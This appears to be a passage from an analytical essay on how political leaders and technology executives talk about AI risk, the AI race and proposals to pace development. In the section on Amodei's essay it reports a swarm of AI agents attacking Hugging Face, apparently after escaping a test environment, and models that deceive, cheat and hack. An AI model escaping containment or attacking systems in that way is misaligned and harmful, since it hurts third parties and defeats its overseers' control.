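| JD Vance, US vice-president, February 2025 | A new industry strangled early | Cautious regulators and self-interested incumbents | Building, deregulation |

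In an interview with *Wired*, Obama distinguished the specialised AI already in use from general AI, which he illustrated with *The Matrix*. He told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry instead about hostile actors breaking into computer systems. He didn't dismiss the possibility of a machine takeover, but he gave officials no reason to spend time on it. Ten years later, at an event in September 2026, he urged Democrats to campaign on AI and sketched a message that began with a plan for safety, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

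Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", which became the standard quotation in writing about an AI race. In the same remarks he mentioned threats that are hard to predict, said that nobody should have a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its AI knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. The promise may have meant little, but most news reports left it out, so his remarks entered the debate as if they were only about a race.

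Von der Leyen and Sunak both read out the *Statement on AI Risk* within five months of its publication, she in her annual State of the Union address and he in a speech a week before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. This is direct evidence that an open letter reached the top of government. Von der Leyen used it to argue for a global framework, including a scientific panel like the one on climate change. Sunak said that people shouldn't be losing sleep over the risk and that some experts think it will never happen, but that the consequences would be so serious that governments had to be able to check. He then announced a safety institute and ruled out hasty regulation. He treated the concern as legitimate without endorsing it, much as many of the researchers in Field's survey did.

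Von der Leyen's language changed after 2023. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she said that the AI race was far from over and that global leadership was "still up for grabs". That May she said that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, which people had once expected to happen around 2050. Dozens of scientists asked her to retract the claim. When the Commission was asked for its evidence, it pointed to remarks by American AI executives. The head of an institution can lend authority to a claim about AGI that she has accepted on trust from people with a commercial interest in it.

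At the same Paris summit, Vance told the other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," and suggested that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. Three months later, a *New York Times* interviewer asked him whether the United States might ever have to pause. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He granted that a pause might be warranted, but didn't want one because of the race with China.

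### The charge of a hoax

In November 2025, well before the alarm of autumn 2026, Donald Trump issued an executive order that places America "in a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). The next month, in The White House's *ENSURING A NATIONAL POLICY FRAMEWORK FOR ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025), he tied leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains" and accused his predecessor of trying to paralyse the industry. Other Republicans used starker language. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI. Two days later Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race", and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero.

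On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down. Reporters asked Trump about it the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins".

A day later he published several posts about AI on his social network, Truth Social. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report, quotes him calling himself the "Hoax Buster" and dismissing as a hoax the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He described it as wilder than the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, or the "Global Warming Scam". The fuller texts in RedState's *Trump* (2026) and The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026), two conservative sites, contain several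 arguments.

Trump questioned the motives of AI leaders who call for regulation, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". People usually take a statement against the speaker's own interest as a sign of sincerity, but Trump found it suspicious. He also had a financial interest in the industry. His 2026 financial disclosures list millions of dollars in purchases of technology shares, including Nvidia and Microsoft, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

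He also questioned the track record of people predicting disaster from AI, claiming that they are the same people who predicted it from climate change. Amodei, Altman and Musk aren't best known for climate activism, so this argument works only for readers who already think all such warnings come from one political camp. He argued that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, though this last claim concedes that there is something to guard against. Finally, he wrote that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that it pleased only China.

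The September posts changed the race frame by shifting the blame from Beijing, where it had been in June, to Americans, whom Trump called "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes this as the "partisan grammar" that Trump's movement has used for a decade, and traces part of the story to Trump's allies. David Sacks, an investor who advises him on AI, had already dismissed the alarm as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

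Calling a warning a hoax implies that nobody honestly believes it, which leaves nobody to debate. Someone who only thinks a forecast is wrong can still debate it with the people who made it. In the terms Deephouse and colleagues use, Trump was trying to move the concern from "debated" to "illegitimate." He was also supplying the elite cue that had been missing. Few Republicans had an established view of AI catastrophe, but most had one about the Russia investigation and the impeachments, which Trump had also called hoaxes.

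Not all Republicans fully agreed with Trump. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said on 13 September that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away", but that the US should not give up its lead over China for them. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him explaining two days later that Trump was only denying that everyone would be "dead in 10 years". Trump had used the word "hoax" more broadly, for AI destroying humanity "and all other things bad". Under Johnson's narrower reading, a Republican could worry about AI without contradicting the president.

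Leaving the White House on 26 September, Trump said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and repeated the comparison with global warming. He also said he would rather not cooperate with China on the technology, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

### Renaming the technology

When Trump announced his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said "I don't like the name artificial anything" and called the technology "pure genius", according to TweakTown's *President Trump wants to rename 'Artificial Intelligence' to something else*. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026)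 reports his reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same speech he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in.

He signed the order a week later, hours after a White House lunch with technology executives. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints it in full. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and must not "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. Statutes and existing regulations and contracts keep their wording. The order justifies the change by citing systems that "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" and create "limitless opportunities". It doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". It doesn't mention China either, although its opening paragraph is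 about American leadership.

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that law as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A program that ranks loan applications would qualify. Under the order's definition, the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence would be a call to ban all AI. Federal officials now need another term for machines that far outperform people.

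The change could also help people who worry about AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word familiar as the name of a danger. Sceptics used to dismiss it as science fiction, which is harder to do when a government uses the word officially. But Trump used it as praise, and Hindustan Times describes the rebranding as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation amid public hostility.

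The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. That day, Trump attacked the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for having said "artificial intelligence" on air. He wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, would "soon be making that term mandatory", according to Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). The commission regulates financial markets, and Trump didn't explain who would have to use the term "super intelligence" or how Atkins could require it.

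Some of the ridicule came from the right. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes Billy Binion of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, who compared the demand to the language policing that conservatives dislike in progressives. The technology's name had become an elite cue, and Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who has broken with Trump, promised to "immediately disregard" anything said by a person who backed the phrase.

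### Shenzhen and Phoenix

Trump sounded milder in November. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, in a session chaired by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he told leaders that "we have to be careful" with super intelligence (SI) and "we have to cherish it". Hürriyet Daily News (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements." He didn't identify the bad elements and went straight on to oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI".

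"Globalist" is an insult in American conservative politics for people who put international institutions above the nation. By using it, Trump turned a question about safety into one about who would be in charge. He no longer needed to call the danger imaginary, because a listener can accept that AI has dangerous elements and still reject a treaty on these grounds. In the longer quotation in The Daily Jagran (2026), he claims that Americans invented SI and calls it the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution. On this view, international rules would take away something that belongs to Americans.

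On 4 December he spoke in Phoenix, where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was breaking ground on a factory. RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026) has a partial transcript. After praising the new name, he said the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care. Minutes later he said "whoever wins SI wins".

Over twelve weeks he went from talking about things that won't happen, to talking about a hoax, to talking about bad elements and a technology that might be too super. These remarks were brief and he announced no measures with them, so they're weak evidence that he had changed his mind. They do show that he could voice some worry without giving up the race, and he kept the same slogan throughout, changing only the initials.

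### The rest of the United Nations, and China

Most other leaders who spoke about AI at the General Assembly in September wanted more control. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, listed runaway AI among the world's existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, and called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. The day before, 22 of the UN's 193 members, led by Finland and Norway, had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, also names Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland among the leaders pressing for stronger controls. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such controls, and his account leaves out leaders who had other priorities.

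The term "pacing" spread quickly. AI company employees used it in their open letter of 28 July, Amodei put it in the title of his September essay, and the Secretary-General had used it by 22 September. Von der Leyen had taken up the idea the week before. In her annual speech she argued that Europe should be as clear about the danger as the technology's own developers were, and she invited the leading labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. Digi24, a Romanian news site, describes her as joining the calls for a pause. It also notes that the timing was awkward, since the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in the race and preparing to invest billions in computing power. Like her earlier prediction about human reasoning, her argument relies on the executives' candour, and it would be weaker if they changed their message.

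Xi has focused instead on unequal access to AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he warned that it could produce "new historical injustices" and proposed open-source AI and help for developing countries as the remedy. Without naming the United States, he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and called for a "symphony of international cooperation". At a later summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform. This would also give poorer countries an alternative to American systems, and China would gain influence if they accepted.

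When Chinese officials talk about security, they sound more like their American counterparts. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and warned that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order. He singled out two American models for their hacking abilities. Xi has also said that the technology must develop under human control. Trump, however, told his followers that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". That claim had some basis, since Beijing had apparently dismissed Silicon Valley's latest warnings, but it left out Xi's position on human control, which would weaken the case for racing.

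### Three vocabularies

American officials under Trump talk about winning, leading and dominance. These words come from sport and war, and they imply an end point. Few of the officials say whether winning would mean building the first system that matches human workers, having the most customers, having the best weapons, or keeping a lasting lead.

Chinese officials favor the words "cooperation", "open" and "controllable", and their statements are easy to misread in translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who asks for it may want to prevent an accident, keep out foreign hackers, suppress political content, or do all three. The phrase usually translated as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so when the Communist Party's Politburo called in April 2023 for attention to its development and to preventing its risks, foreign readers couldn't be sure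 whether the Politburo meant human-level machines or chatbots. Support for "human control" doesn't by itself show that Xi fears the scenario Hinton describes.

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", some of which pose "systemic risk", and avoids the term "AGI". Its preamble lists possible loss of control as one of several such risks, alongside chemical weapons and discrimination. This wording attracts little attention, but it has given the concern some of what Suchman calls cognitive legitimacy, because a company's lawyer can now treat loss of control as a compliance matter without forming an opinion on whether AI could end the world. European leaders add the American vocabulary to these legal terms when they announce investments.

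Leaders can appear to agree when they don't, because they use different words. China's foreign ministry said in September that it "respects" the American change of name. Beijing gave up nothing by saying this and did not commit itself to any view about machines smarter than people.

### What race talk does to warnings

The race frame supports concerns about AI risk in two ways. First, a leader who believes that AI will decide which country prevails has accepted that it may become enormously powerful, which is the premise that sceptics of catastrophe most often dispute. It is then hard to argue that AI could never do anything terrible by accident. Second, the frame makes some dangers respectable in security circles, such as model theft, attacks on infrastructure and AI-designed weapons, because an adversary could be behind them.

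Loss of control over AI doesn't fit the race frame, because the danger would come from one's own side succeeding. Within that frame, proposing to slow down means proposing to lose. Trump said so openly when he claimed that only China was happy about the backlash.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made the classic case against describing AI development as a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and those of somebody winning it. They argued that the rhetoric can do damage even if nobody is racing. It makes deliberation and public consultation seem dispensable, discourages researchers in rival countries from working together on safety, and may lead governments to start the race it describes. An actual race would reward cutting corners, and a victory could concentrate power among very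 few people. They wanted researchers to present AI as a shared project instead.

The argument is about securitization, which AI safety advocates also engage in when they warn of extinction. Buzan and Wæver call the advocates' version macrosecuritization, because the thing to protect is larger than a nation. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied several past attempts at macrosecuritization, including the failed effort to put nuclear weapons under international control after 1945, and concluded that they tend to fail when great powers see each other as the more urgent threat. On that account, Trump's posts and Guterres's speech were competing for officials' attention, and the American audience that mattered most had been hearing about China for years.

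Governments can also direct such language at their own people. Jinghan Zeng, who studies Chinese politics, argued in 2021 that Beijing presented AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local governments, companies and the public behind its plans. Trump seems to do something similar when he cites the AI race in response to opponents of data centres.

Many officials reply that the rivalry is real and that complaining about the word "race" changes nothing. If they are right, a leader who avoids the word is only misleading the public. They can point to the Chinese government's 2017 plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and to US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Both countries' armed forces want AI, and Chen's phrase "main battleground" would fit in a Pentagon document. An official US commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former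 head of Google, concluded in 2021 that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

Critics can accept that competition over chips, exports and weapons is well documented and still dispute the claim that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies that there is one prize, that the first to reach it keeps it, and that coming second is ruinous. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that there was little sign of the Chinese state racing for superintelligence. The Daily Jagran likewise describes China as concentrating on cheap, open models and their use in industry, while American companies pursue AGI. It is hard to be sure of this, because some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also say that AGI is their goal, and a government can change its priorities without announcing it. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, thought in 2021 that military AI didn't meet the usual definition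 of an arms race, but that competition could still push armed forces to deploy systems before they were safe.

The critics have some historical support. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl pointed out in 2022 that the United States had twice raced hard against an opponent that was further behind than Americans thought. Germany had no serious bomb programme for most of the Manhattan Project, and the "missile gap" that John F. Kennedy campaigned on in 1960 was in America's favour. But the Soviet Union was a real rival and later built a huge arsenal, so a race framing can exaggerate a rivalry that does exist.

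A simple model shows how the frame could matter even when the rivalry is real. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Competing teams trade safety for speed, and a number *e* between 0 and 1, which they call enmity, measures how bad each team thinks it would be if another won. A team counts its own safe victory as 1, a rival's safe victory as 1 − *e*, and a disaster as 0. In a simplified version with two countries, the value of a strategy is

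V = p × s + (1 − p) × r × (1 − e)

where *p* is the country's chance of winning, *s* the chance that its own AI is safe, and *r* the chance that the rival's is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country that takes care has a 0.4 chance of winning, with an AI that is 0.95 likely to be safe. Hurrying raises its chance of winning to 0.6 but lowers its AI's chance of being safe to 0.8. The rival's AI is 0.8 likely to be safe in either case. A leader who doesn't mind who wins (*e* = 0) chooses care, valuing it at 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.86 and haste at 0.80. A leader who thinks losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) counts only the chance of winning with a safe AI, which is 0.38 with care and 0.48 with haste. That leader hurries, although hurrying raises the chance of disaster from 0.14 to 0.20. With these numbers, a leader prefers haste whenever *e* is above 0.375.

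"Whoever wins AI wins" is in effect a claim that *e* is close to 1. If an authoritarian government with superintelligence would be as bad as extinction, haste is the right choice on these numbers, and people who favour racing can accept the model. But the slogan leads to a more dangerous choice than the facts justify if it overstates how bad losing would be. The numbers are also based on the assumption that the two countries can't agree to be careful together.

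Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race frame's own premise supports such an agreement. If superintelligence would give its first owner decisive power, then a country about to lose has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes, and the winner has to control a system that nobody has controlled before. So a leader who takes the slogan seriously should want a deal, provided each side can check that the other is keeping to it. Sceptics think the argument fails on this condition, because software is much easier to hide than missiles. In September, Trump refused to cooperate for a different reason, that America was "leading by a lot". That reason would no longer apply if he came to believe the lead was shrinking.

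## What technology executives have said, and whether their warnings are credible

Politicians take many of their claims about AGI from the people who build it. The European Commission, for example, relied on such claims when scientists asked for its evidence. Technology executives know better than almost anyone what their systems can do, but their warnings are hard to weigh because they also stand to gain or lose a great deal from what the public believes about those systems.

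### AGI as an economic event

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". According to *The Information*, a technology news site, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, went further by tying AGI to profit, treating it as a system able to earn about $100 billion.

In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called companies' claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said that the real test was world economic growth of 10% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in about seven years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

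Other executives promise great scientific advances. Dario Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI causes deaths, and that stopping the development of AI that could have prevented deaths is "a form of murder".

Andreessen's argument depends on how much delaying AI would reduce the risk of human extinction. Suppose, as a rough figure, that AI would eventually save 20 million lives a year, so that a year's delay would lead to 20 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by a quarter of a percentage point (0.0025 × 8 billion = 20 million). Andreessen avoids this trade-off by putting the risk at almost zero. In another 2023 essay, he called the idea that AI would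 decide to kill humanity "a profound category error".

Executives disagree more openly about jobs. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI runs on, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says.

All these forecasts help to justify enormous spending. Huang told investors in August 2025 that the world could spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. Mark Zuckerberg said the following month that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate for Meta, but that reaching superintelligence too slowly was the bigger risk. By November Trump's adviser David Sacks was using the spending itself as an argument, writing that AI investment accounted for half of America's economic growth and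 that a reversal would risk a recession. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares such promises to those he has heard about fusion energy, where utopia is always one round of investment away. He adds that superintelligence, unlike fusion, has no agreed measure of success.

### What they tell investors, legislators and the public

Sam Altman's statements about AGI have varied more than most executives'. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2019 he told an audience of investors that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. OpenAI told investors in its documents that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate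 committee that a federal agency license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

By September 2026 he was emphasising danger again. He told *Fortune* that it was "unacceptable" to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026).

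Amodei has been more consistent, though he also changes his emphasis with his audience. In 2023 he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people could misuse AI "on a grand scale", especially in biology, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. His essays for the public describe cures for disease and also warn about jobs and loss of control. Anthropic has told investors that its total addressable market is $30 trillion, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* That is the revenue available if a company won every possible customer, and it equals roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. Much of it would have to come from money that employers now spend on wages, which would mean people losing their jobs.

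Zuckerberg argued in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, that no handful of companies or governments should hold the power of advanced AI. He discussed regulation in terms of a race, saying that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's leadership, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*. Huang, who was seeking permission to sell more chips to China, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and complained about American regulation.

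None of this proves dishonesty. A technology that could do most jobs would plausibly be profitable, disruptive and dangerous, so Amodei's three accounts are consistent. Altman's two Senate appearances are harder to reconcile, because he gave opposite advice on nearly the same policy. He may have changed his mind, but by 2025 OpenAI also had much more to lose from a licensing agency.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

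Amodei had been issuing warnings all year. In a 38-page essay in January, he said that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and called the transition "inevitable", as Axios reported in *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). On 12 September 2026, he went further and asked for slower progress, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He says it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

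His second reason is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack did little economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He also explains why he didn't support the 2023 pause letter. He writes that it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models of the time were so weak that studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His claim about the value of extra time is the most important in the essay and the hardest to check,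 since nobody knows how much progress alignment researchers would make in a year.

*The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), an economic analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, questions whether the incident supports the case for a global agreement on the speed of AI development. If agents escaped from a badly configured test environment, it argues, companies could build better environments, report incidents quickly and pay for the damage they cause without such an agreement. Amodei would presumably answer that containment has to keep working even when AI systems improve faster than the environments built to contain them.

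The first of his plan's three steps is for each leading company to host outside evaluators permanently and give them nearly the same access as employees. The evaluators would check training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, promising the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They might limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI, or agree that once a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, it must pass safety checks before training continues. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains why this could be illegal. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and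 if a court decides that an agreement has no purpose beyond that, it is unlikely to accept the companies' safety reasons as a defense. Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate or to waive the rules.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The essay also proposes tighter controls on chip exports to China, so its plan would require Beijing to agree to slow down while the US tries to widen its lead.

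In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What the other executives agreed to

Altman and Musk endorsed the September essay the day it appeared. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The next day he added that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports.

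Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and he promoted his own proposal for an industry standards body. Nadella backed independent evaluation. He then argued that a handful of companies must not control the frontier and that businesses should avoid depending on any one model provider, something Microsoft sells its customers the means to do.

The executives agreed on outside evaluators and on the word "pace", but none of the published endorsements named a speed, a limit on computing power or a date. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

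On 15 September, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, writing that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace by itself. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports his reasons, which are that customers will abandon agents that don't follow instructions and that companies that cause harm face liability. He supported independent evaluators and said that labs should devote most of their computing power to serving people, as Meta had promised to do, rather than to racing towards self-improvement. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking other labs to wait.

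Zuckerberg's argument works best for ordinary harms. A company whose agent deletes a customer's files loses that customer. Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because no company can pay more than it is worth, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. A company that expects to pay for only a small part of the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it. His position also makes coordination harder for everyone else. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued in October that Meta's refusal ended any hope of a pacing agreement now that its models were competitive, since such agreements fail if one party doesn't comply.

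Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, soon sounded much more alarmed. On 22 November, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Wang published an essay that opened with "Superintelligence is arriving". He argued that AI now has the raw intelligence to surpass people in every field, but still lacks specialist know-how, "plumbing" and time to run experiments. He expects AI to automate AI research because he thinks it demands less intellect than proving the Riemann hypothesis. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement, or over a system 1,000 times smarter than they are.

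Wang also criticized what he thought was a common belief in his industry, that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem is making it safe. He called this "lazy" thinking and wrote that society shouldn't accept a "handover" to AI. Avoiding one, he wrote, would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path. The next day he cited the Muse delay and Meta's promise about computing power as evidence that the company is concerned about safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He announced no new restriction on Meta Superintelligence Labs, which he runs.

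### Advertising, capture and an excuse to race

Critics make several accusations against executives who warn about AI, and the evidence for one may not support another. One is that the warnings are advertisements, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. In September Huang said that AI labs stressed security problems because they were about to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. This suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to publish and got worldwide press coverage for it. The company released the full model nine months later, and no disaster followed.

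However, danger helps sell only certain products. A bank might buy a hacking tool because it is frighteningly good at finding weaknesses, but it has no reason to want an agent that ignores its instructions and attacks strangers, which is the danger Amodei describes. Executives who cared only about sales would make their products sound powerful by talking about misuse by criminals. They would keep quiet about loss of control, because it suggests that the product is defective.

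Critics also accuse companies of inviting regulation to protect themselves from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Andreessen applies to AI an older story about alcohol prohibition, in which "Baptists" sincerely want a ban and "bootleggers" support it because they profit. In his view, executives who seek government licences are bootleggers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called Amodei's plan "a cartel by any other name".

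Regulation can favour large companies because part of its cost is fixed. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If the law required anything similar, a start-up could not afford the $200 million a year. The magazine also alleges that METR, the evaluator Amodei named in his essay, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. If this is right, METR's independence depends on how the funding works, and a public regulator would be easier to trust.

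A coordinated slowdown could also preserve a leader's advantage. If a rival is three months behind and both companies halve their speed, the rival would then be six months behind. But limits that begin at a certain level of capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. Whether Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic therefore depends on details he hasn't settled.

For those who take the danger seriously, the worst accusation is that executives use their warnings to excuse racing to build AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. Musk later signed the pause letter the same month he incorporated xAI. Amodei argues that if careful companies abstained, authoritarian states would get the technology. He concedes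 that his strategy works better when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Anthropic thereby draws other companies into two races, one towards safety practices he considers inadequate and one towards superintelligence.

The strength of the excuse depends on what would happen if a careful company withdrew. Staying does little harm, and may raise standards, if its rivals would progress just as fast without it. But if its competition makes them hurry, the company is causing part of the danger it warns about. Anthropic and OpenAI were leading the field by 2026, so neither can easily claim that its presence made no difference.

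The accusers also have financial interests. A slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, Andreessen's firm owns shares in AI start-ups, and Cohere competes with Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check their arguments, but do not show that the arguments are wrong.

### How far the replies go

One reply is that some warnings are older than the companies. Alan Turing, who had no commercial interest in AI, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Altman published his blog post ten months before OpenAI was founded. Amodei points to his research on AI's risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. That research concerned accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it shows an early interest in safety but is little evidence that he was worried about extinction. Altman's post is also weaker evidence than it seems, because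 he soon used the same fear to recruit a co-founder.

Early warnings show that executives didn't invent the danger to sell chatbots. But the executives may have sincerely held a belief that later became useful to them, and people rarely examine beliefs they profit from.

A second reply is that people with no financial stake, such as Hinton and Bengio, say the same things. Others were willing to give up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity.

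This is the best answer to the charge that the warnings are advertising, because advertising cannot explain what these people did. It supports the claim that the danger is real, or at least that informed people sincerely believe it is. But it doesn't support any particular executive's proposed remedy, since a retired professor can be right about the risk while an executive uses that risk to get a convenient law.

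The third reply is that companies have made sacrifices for caution. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. Judging the claim requires knowing what the company gave up in each case and whether it would have acted the same way anyway.

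### When a warning is against the speaker's interest

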